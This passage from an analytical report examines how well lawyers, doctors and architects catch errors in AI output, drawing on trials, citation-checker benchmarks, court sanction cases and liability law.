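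Yuvaraj offers this as a theoretical argument and didn't measure how long lawyers take. In a later commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls it a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts.

Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates the argument with a research task that would take a lawyer 10 hours. An AI tool does it almost at once, citing 25 cases. Confirming that each case exists and supports the argument could take eight hours or more, but the lawyer would also have read cases if she had done the research herself. If she would have read the same 25, she would have spent most of those eight hours anyway. The check adds the time she spends on cases that turn out to be fake or irrelevant, and on searching for those the tool missed.

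A critic makes a similar point in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025). Lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and the critic thinks editing a decent draft is faster than writing one, even with verification. The critic also objects that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data and relies too heavily on general-purpose chatbots. The second objection is weaker, since Yuvaraj's commentary also cites a study that found errors in tools made for law firms. A reader replied below the article that establishing that a case doesn't exist can take a long time, and that checking for what AI omits is as much a part of the burden as checking what it includes. Neither the critic nor the reader gave data on how long the checking takes.

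The critic adds that the technology is improving quickly. Better tools make a draft more likely to be sound before anyone checks it, but they don't make it quicker to read 25 cases. As long as the rules require lawyers to read every case, lawyers will spend the same hours checking and find fewer errors. The paradox could therefore get worse for court filings as AI improves, unless automated checkers become reliable enough to replace some of the reading.

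Besides saving time, AI can improve the quality of legal work. *AI Legal Labor and the Jevons Paradox* (2026) argues that clients and courts will come to expect the thoroughness that AI makes possible, so lawyers will spend some of the time they save improving their work. A lawyer might spend 10 hours on a brief with or without AI, but write a better one with it.

Williams attributes the paradox to the lack of evidence on error rates and lists several options for lawyers who find checking too burdensome. One is to divide up the task and use AI only for the parts where they know how reliable it is and can check the result.

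The time she saves then depends on the task. AI can save a lot of time when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a case that supports an unusual argument. It can also save time when one test covers hundreds of similar outputs, as with the contracts. But if a single missed decision could lose the case, Yuvaraj is probably right, because the lawyer has to do the research herself anyway. She could still use the tool afterwards to look for decisions she missed.

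## How well people and software catch AI errors

In experiments, even doctors trained to question AI missed many errors, especially when the AI's answer seemed well supported. Software that checks legal citations can find most planted errors, but it also raises many false alarms.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product would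 probably be wrong less often, but doctors who rarely see it fail might trust it more.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, held in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

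Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning at an average of 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. Both groups got sound advice on three of the cases, so the loss on the other three was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. It might have been larger still if all the doctors had looked at the advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

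The course didn't make these doctors immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show this because it had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals that did make the second comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice left them less accurate than they had been on their own. The same review notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong output.

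### When a source seems to support the error

Many newer tools show their sources so that doctors can check an answer, which the FDA also wants from software it exempts from device rules. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well this works. They built CORA, an AI tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering questions about skin disease. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answer.

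The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The sources helped indicate whether CORA was right. It was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question thought at least one source supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

But the clue misled doctors when CORA was wrong. In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA disagreed. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive-looking sources at random, so harder questions could explain some of the difference.

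Still, these doctors had looked at the sources and judged them before deciding, which is much of what guidance on human review calls for. But CORA had chosen the sources, so the check was not fully independent of the tool. A doctor who searched the guidelines herself might have found a passage that CORA hadn't shown her. A lawyer who reads only the cases that an AI tool cites has the same problem.

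### Messages and medical notes

Doctors may be less alert when approving routine text than when solving a diagnostic puzzle. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Between 13 and 15 participants failed to deal properly with the errors. On average, doctors missed two thirds of the flawed messages (PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Yet 75% of the participants thought the drafts were safe.

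If doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts but sent fewer than half unedited, some doctors must have edited a draft without fixing its error. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor who edited a draft also checked its facts.

Doctors seem to edit AI drafts more in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. They may have been more careful with real patients, or the drafts may have been too long.

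A Dartmouth study gives some support to the second explanation. Researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and built a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies (Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026)). Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the AI drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Doctors would have to catch these problems, but the findings don't show how many they do catch.

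The most encouraging figures come from notes made by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition tries to transcribe every word, so many of its mistakes look odd on the page. The paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

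Few studies have compared AI drafts from real clinics with the notes doctors signed, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*. More such studies would show what doctors change. Researchers would also need recordings of the visits to find out which errors doctors miss.

### What helps people check

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to help doctors decide which AI advice to question. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from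 three AI models of different families.

Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, which is the kind of evidence Williams wants lawyers to have. The light seems more useful for directing attention because it differs from case to case. But it depends on other AI models, so it could show green for an error that all of them make.

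Explanations have had mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which doctors were most accurate when the model set out its reasoning step by step. Their accuracy was 12.2% higher than without AI and 7.2% higher than with the model's standard output. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Doctors can check step-by-step reasoning for mistakes, but a highlighted area on an image may show only which part of the image influenced the software's output.

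People also need a reason to check. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that people stop checking when the effort outweighs the benefit they expect. Cao cites a report that found fabricated citations in at least 50 of 300 papers submitted to an AI conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers, and none had noticed. The reviewers could have looked up the references, but they had many papers to read and little to lose by not checking.

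Cao thinks lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because they risk court sanctions. This is plausible, but Cao gives no figures on how many lawyers check or how well. Cao also considers checking intact in medicine because clinicians still review AI output, but the doctors in Biro's study reviewed the drafts and still missed most of the errors.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

Doctors can't exercise independent judgment without the skill to do the task themselves, and a Polish study published in 2025 suggested that AI might erode this skill. Four centres had introduced software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Doctors found at least one adenoma,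 a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the software could have caused the fall. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and Zhou thinks some bias probably remains even though the researchers adjusted for this. She also points out that they did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths anyway. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

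A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
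|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. But three of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and the results for the experienced doctors don't rule out a modest decline.

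The two studies also differed in whether doctors were still using AI. The Polish doctors were using it on some patients when researchers measured how they did without it on others, whereas the doctors in Norway no longer had the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital whose software breaks down for a month, but less so for one whose doctors use AI on most patients and still have to notice when it is wrong.

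Both studies also followed doctors who had learned the examination before they used AI, so neither can show what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start.

### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues, whose count of fabricated citations in court filings appeared earlier, also tested how well AI models find bad citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before such briefs were likely to contain AI-generated text, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by AI models about what a case had decided, and checked each one by hand. The full set contained 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 had an error.

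They then ran several AI models as agents on 390 of the 1,300 excerpts. The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and read the opinions they found. The table gives recall, the share of real errors that a checker finds, for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's agent Claude Code.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
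| The case name and the citation don't match | 100% | 83.8% |
| The quotation is wrong | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The brief misrepresents what the case decided | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |

The 3.6% figure is consistent with Claude Code's overall recall, even though it looks like a misprint. Page numbers are hard for any of these models to check because, for many cases, they are available only in commercial databases.

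GPT-5 found more errors, but its precision, the share of alarms that are real errors, was only 40.8%. A lawyer using it would have to check about three false alarms for every two real errors. Claude Code's precision was 76.1%, or about one false alarm for every three real errors. This gave it a higher F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 68.8% compared with 55.0% for GPT-5. For a lawyer who will check every alarm anyway, GPT-5 is the safer choice because it misses fewer errors.

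Precision would probably be lower on ordinary briefs, because they contain fewer errors than the test did. If errors were ten times rarer and the number of false alarms stayed the same, only about 6% of GPT-5's alarms and 24% of Claude Code's would be real, and lawyers might soon start ignoring the alarms.

Some false alarms came from gaps in the free archive. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5 and 10.9% for Claude Code. A commercial database should help, but self-represented litigants can rarely afford one. A few other alarms were correct, as the agents found more than 10 typing errors that the people who wrote the original briefs had missed.

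The perfect scores for non-existent cases came from a test that was easier than real use. The researchers made up citations to law report series that don't exist, whereas a chatbot usually invents a plausible case in a real series. The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations each, yet GPT-5 still ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of them. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may well do better.

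AI citations are becoming harder to check. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. A lawyer may recognise a famous case and notice that its description is wrong, but she has to look up an obscure one. The fabrication rates the researchers measured for ChatGPT models up to late 2025 cover only non-existent cases and mismatched names, so they understate the total number of errors.

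None of the planted errors was an omission, so the results don't show whether software can find those.

### When human review makes the result worse

Human review can do harm when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases using conventional resources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

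In a second trial by Goh's group, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better than doctors without it, though they took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. *AI Consilium* notes that doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

Chanda and colleagues report enough counts in the CORA study to calculate that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors who reviewed its answers were right in 608, so on average they would have done better by accepting every answer. They reached the right answer in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong, but the wrong answer in 67 where it was right.

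Whether a review helps depends on how accurate the AI is and how often the reviewer changes its answers for better or worse. If a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, s the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, and h the chance that they spoil a right one, the accuracy after review is:

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)s

Review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)s is greater than ah, where a is the share of cases the AI gets right, s is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and h is the share of its right answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. In the CORA study, s was 31/92, or about 0.34, and h was 67/644, or about 0.10. At those rates, the doctors' review would have raised accuracy only if CORA had been right less than about 76% of the time. If an AI were right 99% of the time and reviewers still corrected a third of its errors, review would raise accuracy only if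 they spoiled fewer than about one in 300 of its right answers.

This is a serious objection to rules that require a person to review everything. As AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. The FSMB's advice to record reasons for rejecting an AI's recommendation might discourage doctors from overriding the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

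One reply is that these experiments leave out much of what a doctor can contribute. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials have used written cases rather than live consultations. In a written case, somebody has already gathered the facts. In a clinic, the doctor might notice that a patient is limping or too embarrassed to answer a question, and the AI may not have that information. The CORA results come from multiple-choice questions about skin disease, which gave the doctors even less chance to use such information.

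Another reply is that the calculation treats all errors alike. A reviewer who introduces two harmless errors but prevents one fatal overdose makes patients safer, even though the final answers are less accurate overall. To show whether review is worthwhile, the trials would have to weight errors by the harm they cause.

Somebody has to be accountable for the decision, as defenders of human review can also point out, but that person doesn't have to second-guess every answer the AI gives. A doctor could be accountable for choosing a well-tested tool and following its advice, although the FSMB would then have to change its demand for an independent reason.

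The objection seems to apply to some kinds of review much more than others. The doctors in these trials mostly compared the AI's opinion with their own. A lawyer who looks up a case in a complete database is checking a fact, and she will almost never conclude that a real case is fake, so her h is close to zero. The check therefore improves the brief however good the AI is, and the only question is whether it is worth the time. The same is true when a doctor checks a draft note against the patient's list of allergies or an architect measures the width of a stair.

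Much professional work involves questions that are partly matters of opinion, such as whether a case supports an argument. Some questions about building codes are too, as the graders' disagreements in Qiu and colleagues' fire-code test showed. That test measured how well models answer, not how well architects catch the models' mistakes. But an architect who overrules an AI on a question experts disagree on could easily replace a right answer with a wrong one.

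Rules that simply tell professionals to "review" AI output don't distinguish between looking something up and giving a second opinion. The case for requiring professionals to look things up is strong and doesn't depend on the reviewer being cleverer than the AI. A rule requiring a second opinion would be easier to defend if it applied where the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, such as what a doctor saw when she examined the patient.

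## Who discovers failures and who pays for them

If the person who signs the work misses an AI error, it may remain uncorrected unless someone else has a reason to look for it. In court, the opposing party usually has a reason. A patient's next doctor has less reason to doubt a note, and few people check the dimensions of a stair once a building is open.

### Errors in court papers

Opposing lawyers often expose fabricated citations, though judges sometimes find them first, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Cases are public, so opposing lawyers can look up the citations, and they can receive money if they find fakes. For example, an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered fake citations in their filing.

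Opponents are also well placed to notice omissions. A lawyer looking for decisions that help her client will often find the ones that the other side's AI tool left out. In the Buffalo example, the brief omitted a decisive appeal ruling, and the opposing lawyer would probably have built his own brief around it.

But opposing lawyers don't always check citations. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a woman who had tripped on a loose brick appealed after losing to the city and a landowner. While preparing for the hearing in spring 2026, the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases in her brief and ten more that it misrepresented. Neither defendant's lawyer had mentioned them. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the city's lawyer said she had concentrated on the part of the brief about the city. Both defendants won the appeal. They may have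 seen little need to check the citations because they had already won once.

Judges are losing patience with lawyers who miss fake citations in their opponents' filings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California appeal that cost a lawyer $10,000, the judges refused to award the other side its legal fees because it had not alerted them to the fake citations. A Minnesota judge complained in *Nuvola v. Wright* that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense" but did not sanction the lawyer who had missed his opponent's fake cases. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* quotes Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, who sees a slippery slope in sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate. Refusing to award fees is milder than a sanction, but the client may be the one who loses the money.

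Liu and colleagues point out that this channel moves the work of checking from the person who used AI to opponents, law clerks and judges. It is a useful backstop, but a lawyer who relies on it saves time by using theirs.

### Errors in rulings

A fake case becomes harder to remove once a judge has signed an order that cites it. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a man wanted shared custody of the family dog. His former partner relied on a fake California Supreme Court decision that she had found in an article on Reddit, and his lawyer didn't look it up. When the court asked his lawyer to write up its ruling, she cited the fake decision in her draft, and the court approved the draft.

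She challenged the citation only on appeal. The former partner's lawyer first defended it with more invented details. She later explained that she had assumed someone had already checked the citations in the official court record. In March 2026 the appeal judges agreed that the lower court should not have relied on fictional cases, but upheld the order because the man's lawyer had drafted it without objecting to them (The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026)). They fined the former partner's lawyer $5,000.

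The wife in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, did better because she pointed out the two fictitious cases in the order against her. Her husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were bogus, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. In May 2026, in *Payne v. State*, Georgia's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had drafted an order citing fake cases, and told the trial judge to issue a new one without them. A month later, the state's Court of Appeals criticised another order drafted by a lawyer, which cited at least one fake case and ignored binding precedent (Berman (2026), in *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*).

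### Errors in medical notes and buildings

In medicine, no opposing party benefits from finding a mistake in a doctor's note, though the patient may notice one. In a large American survey that Bell and colleagues published in 2020, before AI scribes were common, about one in five patients who had read a note reported a mistake in it. About two in five of those patients thought the mistake was serious. But many patients never read their notes, and those who do are more likely to spot a drug they never took than a symptom the note leaves out.

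Even if the patient is harmed and sues, other doctors may learn nothing from the case. Most malpractice cases end in settlements that stay out of the public record, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Radiology leaves better evidence than most fields. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images, which would make it easier to prove that a radiologist dismissed something the software had flagged.

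Plan reviewers at the local building department check an architect's plans for errors, and some departments now use AI as well. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California offered the city and county software from Archistar that checks plans for rebuilt homes against local codes. Such software could apply a width limit more consistently than a tired reviewer, but it would still pass the 44-inch stair from the earlier example if it used the figure of 120 people in the architect's code study. The architect's tool and the department's could also miss the same local amendment.

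A contractor may notice during construction that a duct runs through the stair, by which point moving it is expensive. If nobody notices, the error can last for years. California generally allows lawsuits over property damage from hidden construction defects until ten years after a building is substantially complete. The building department's approval doesn't make the stair legal, because under the International Building Code, which most American jurisdictions adopt in some form, a permit does not authorise a violation.

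### What sanction counts measure

A fabricated citation appears in a tracker only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and the tracker's maintainers find the decision. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada’s fictitious case law crisis* makes this point about a Canadian count of 249, which leaves out every fake citation that got past both the parties and the judge.

A tracker's total can rise even when the number of bad filings falls. Suppose 1,000 filings contain fake citations one year. If someone notices 40% of them, judges mention half of those in their decisions, and a tracker finds 80% of the decisions, it will list 160. Suppose the next year there are only 800 such filings, but opponents check more carefully, so 60% are noticed. If the other rates stay the same, the tracker will list 192.

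Trackers also record some decisions late. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites one with 2,203 court matters, of which 1,264 date from 2026, leaving 939 from earlier years. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Law put the total in Damien Charlotin's database at 712. If both figures come from his database, as seems likely, he added more than 200 of the older decisions after Bloomberg Law's count. A fall in the count for the most recent months, like the one he described in November 2026, could therefore shrink as more decisions are added.

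A federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026). An opponent has to read the cited case to find these, so error counts could fall because the remaining errors are harder to see.

The counts are also not a reliable measure of who makes the most errors. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% of the firms were small or had only one lawyer. Small firms may check less, but large firms also have more staff to find an error before filing. Counting fines would be even less reliable. New York's state judges dealt with fake citations and similar errors in at least 13 cases over about a year, six of them involving self-represented litigants, but did not impose large fines on non-lawyers (Bloomberg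 Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026)).

Medicine and architecture seem to have no comparable public count. Lawyers may therefore seem to have the worst AI problem partly because their errors are the easiest to prove.

### When relying on AI is negligent

A court would ask whether the professional's reliance on AI was reasonable, because using AI is not negligent in itself. For a doctor, that includes whether others in the field would have relied on the same advice (Super Lawyers' *AI in Healthcare*). Expert witnesses usually help the court decide what the standard of care required.

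American courts sometimes use the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a lawyer would spend $50 of her time looking up a case that has a 1% chance of being fake, and a fake case would cost her client $20,000. The expected loss is $200, so she should look it up. If a better tool cuts the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss is only $20, and the formula no longer requires the check. Court rules still would, so she could breach her duty to the court without being negligent towards her client.

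The formula is harder to apply to a doctor. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of software that detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see. No amount of effort would let a doctor verify the finding directly, so B is effectively infinite, and under the formula she would never be careless for failing to do so. This seems right about checking the pattern itself, but she could still order another scan or a biopsy, and a court could ask whether those would have been reasonable.

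Someone suing for negligence must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* lists dismissal, sanctions and extra legal costs among the ways an invented case can harm a client. But a client who loses may have had a weak case anyway. In June 2026, a Michigan appeal court sanctioned a lawyer who had cited AI-invented precedent while representing a patient suing a hospital, and the patient also failed to get a new trial (Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney’s AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026)). To recover the value of that lawsuit from the lawyer, the patient would generally have to prove that a competent lawyer would have won it.

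A doctor can be liable for following bad advice from software or for rejecting good advice. She may have to explain why she trusted the software or why she ignored its warning. Rejecting good advice could be worse for her, because the patient's lawyer can simply argue that the software was right and she ignored it.

### How mock jurors judged radiologists

No court seems to have published a decision on how AI advice affects a doctor's negligence, so the best evidence comes from experiments. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. They varied what participants learned about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

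| What the mock jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| AI found the bleed, but the radiologist did not | Nearly three quarters |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but jurors judged it more harshly when the software had been right. They were not similarly harsh when the radiologist had agreed with software that was wrong. A radiologist worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow AI even when she doubts it. Baird warns that this will mean unnecessary scans, anxiety and higher costs for patients.

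Telling jurors the software's error rates helped the radiologist, because the jurors learned that the software makes mistakes too. Hospitals could collect these figures for patient safety, and their doctors might also need them in court.

In a second experiment, 282 participants judged a radiologist who had dismissed a bleed that the AI flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, but only 53% did when the radiologist had read it before seeing the result and again afterwards. The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first study, so reading the scan independently first may remove most of the penalty, though it takes longer.

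These participants judged short written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and lawyers on both sides and discuss the case with each other. Those differences might weaken the effect, or a good lawyer might strengthen it by repeating that the computer had found the bleed.

### What reaches hospitals and developers

A hospital can be liable for its own decisions as well as for a doctor it employs. Htin argues that an organisation should count as negligent if it makes someone responsible for checking AI but doesn't design the work so that they can. This would cover the clinic Giorgetti and colleagues imagined, which gave its doctors too many patients to review the software's suggestions properly.

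Doctors disagree about how far developers should share legal responsibility. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be responsible for a harmful AI result, and another 41% preferred to share responsibility with the manufacturer.

American courts have no settled rule on product liability for AI that gets the law wrong, but related claims are making some progress. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* notes that a New York trial judge allowed claims over the design of an algorithm to go ahead in *Nazario v. ByteDance*. In California, a Florida pastor is suing OpenAI over health advice from ChatGPT that he blames for a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* describes the suit as reportedly the first of its kind. OpenAI responds that the chatbot is not intended for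 diagnosis or treatment. The pastor got the advice directly from ChatGPT. If it had come through a doctor, OpenAI could also have argued that the doctor should have caught the error.

California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability merely because an AI system acted autonomously. It applies to users of AI as well as developers, so a lawyer couldn't rely on that excuse either. But according to Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), the statute doesn't settle how to divide the loss between users and developers. Yao proposes using logs of the interaction to find where the system or the person departed from the agreed task. When a person acts on an AI system's expert-sounding advice, Yao would borrow from the law on malpractice and negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information that someone relies on).

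The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove how an AI system caused the harm, a court must presume the link once the victim shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut that presumption. The directive covers injury and some property damage but not purely financial loss, so it could help a patient hurt by faulty diagnostic software but not a client who lost a contract dispute because of a case that AI invented.

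### Blame without control

Rules that make one person sign for AI's work can put the blame for a failure on someone who had little power to prevent it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the nearest human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor was actually losing coolant. The control room didn't show them the cooling-water level directly, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with a filter. The operators did make the accident worse, but early news coverage focused on their errors much more than on the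 design and management that had misled them.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares the demands of 41 policies on human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. Most of the research suggested that people could not reliably do what the policies required. Green concludes that such policies give false reassurance and let agencies and vendors shift blame onto junior staff. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

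Green mainly studied government algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. An official can't look up whether such a prediction is right, but a lawyer can look up a case in a database. A lawyer who cites a fake case without checking is therefore hardly a moral crumple zone. The objection is much stronger for a doctor whose hospital chose the software, set her schedule and didn't tell her the software's error rates. If the hospital disciplines her and changes nothing else, the next doctor will probably make the same mistake.

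### The case for one answerable person

Sharing responsibility can also make people careless. In both the Butler Snow case and *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, invented material reached a court partly because one person left the checking to another. A person who knows she alone is accountable for the work has a clearer reason to check it, or to refuse a tool she can't check.

Victims can also get compensation more easily when one person is answerable. A patient who received the wrong dose may not know whether the model, the hospital's settings or the doctor was at fault. Yao warns that victims may get nothing if courts have no workable way to divide the blame. A patient who can sue the doctor or the doctor's employer doesn't have to solve that problem first. Where the law makes several wrongdoers jointly liable, the patient can collect the full amount from one of them, who can then seek a share from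 the others.

This seems a good answer to Elish as long as the doctor can recover damages from whoever controlled the system. Contracts may prevent that, because software vendors often limit their liability to roughly one year of a customer's fees. If a clinic pays $12,000 a year for a tool and an error costs $2 million, such a limit would leave the clinic, the doctor and their insurers with nearly all the loss.

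The insurers may not pay either. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. It removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Those are for general liability policies, however, which mostly cover accidents rather than professional mistakes. Htin expects insurers to encourage precautions by charging careful firms less, but an exclusion removes that incentive along with the cover. An architect with such a policy could still lose her licence over a stair that AI had drawn too narrow, but the people injured on it could recover only what she and her firm could afford to pay.

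## Records, sampling and testing that would show a check was made

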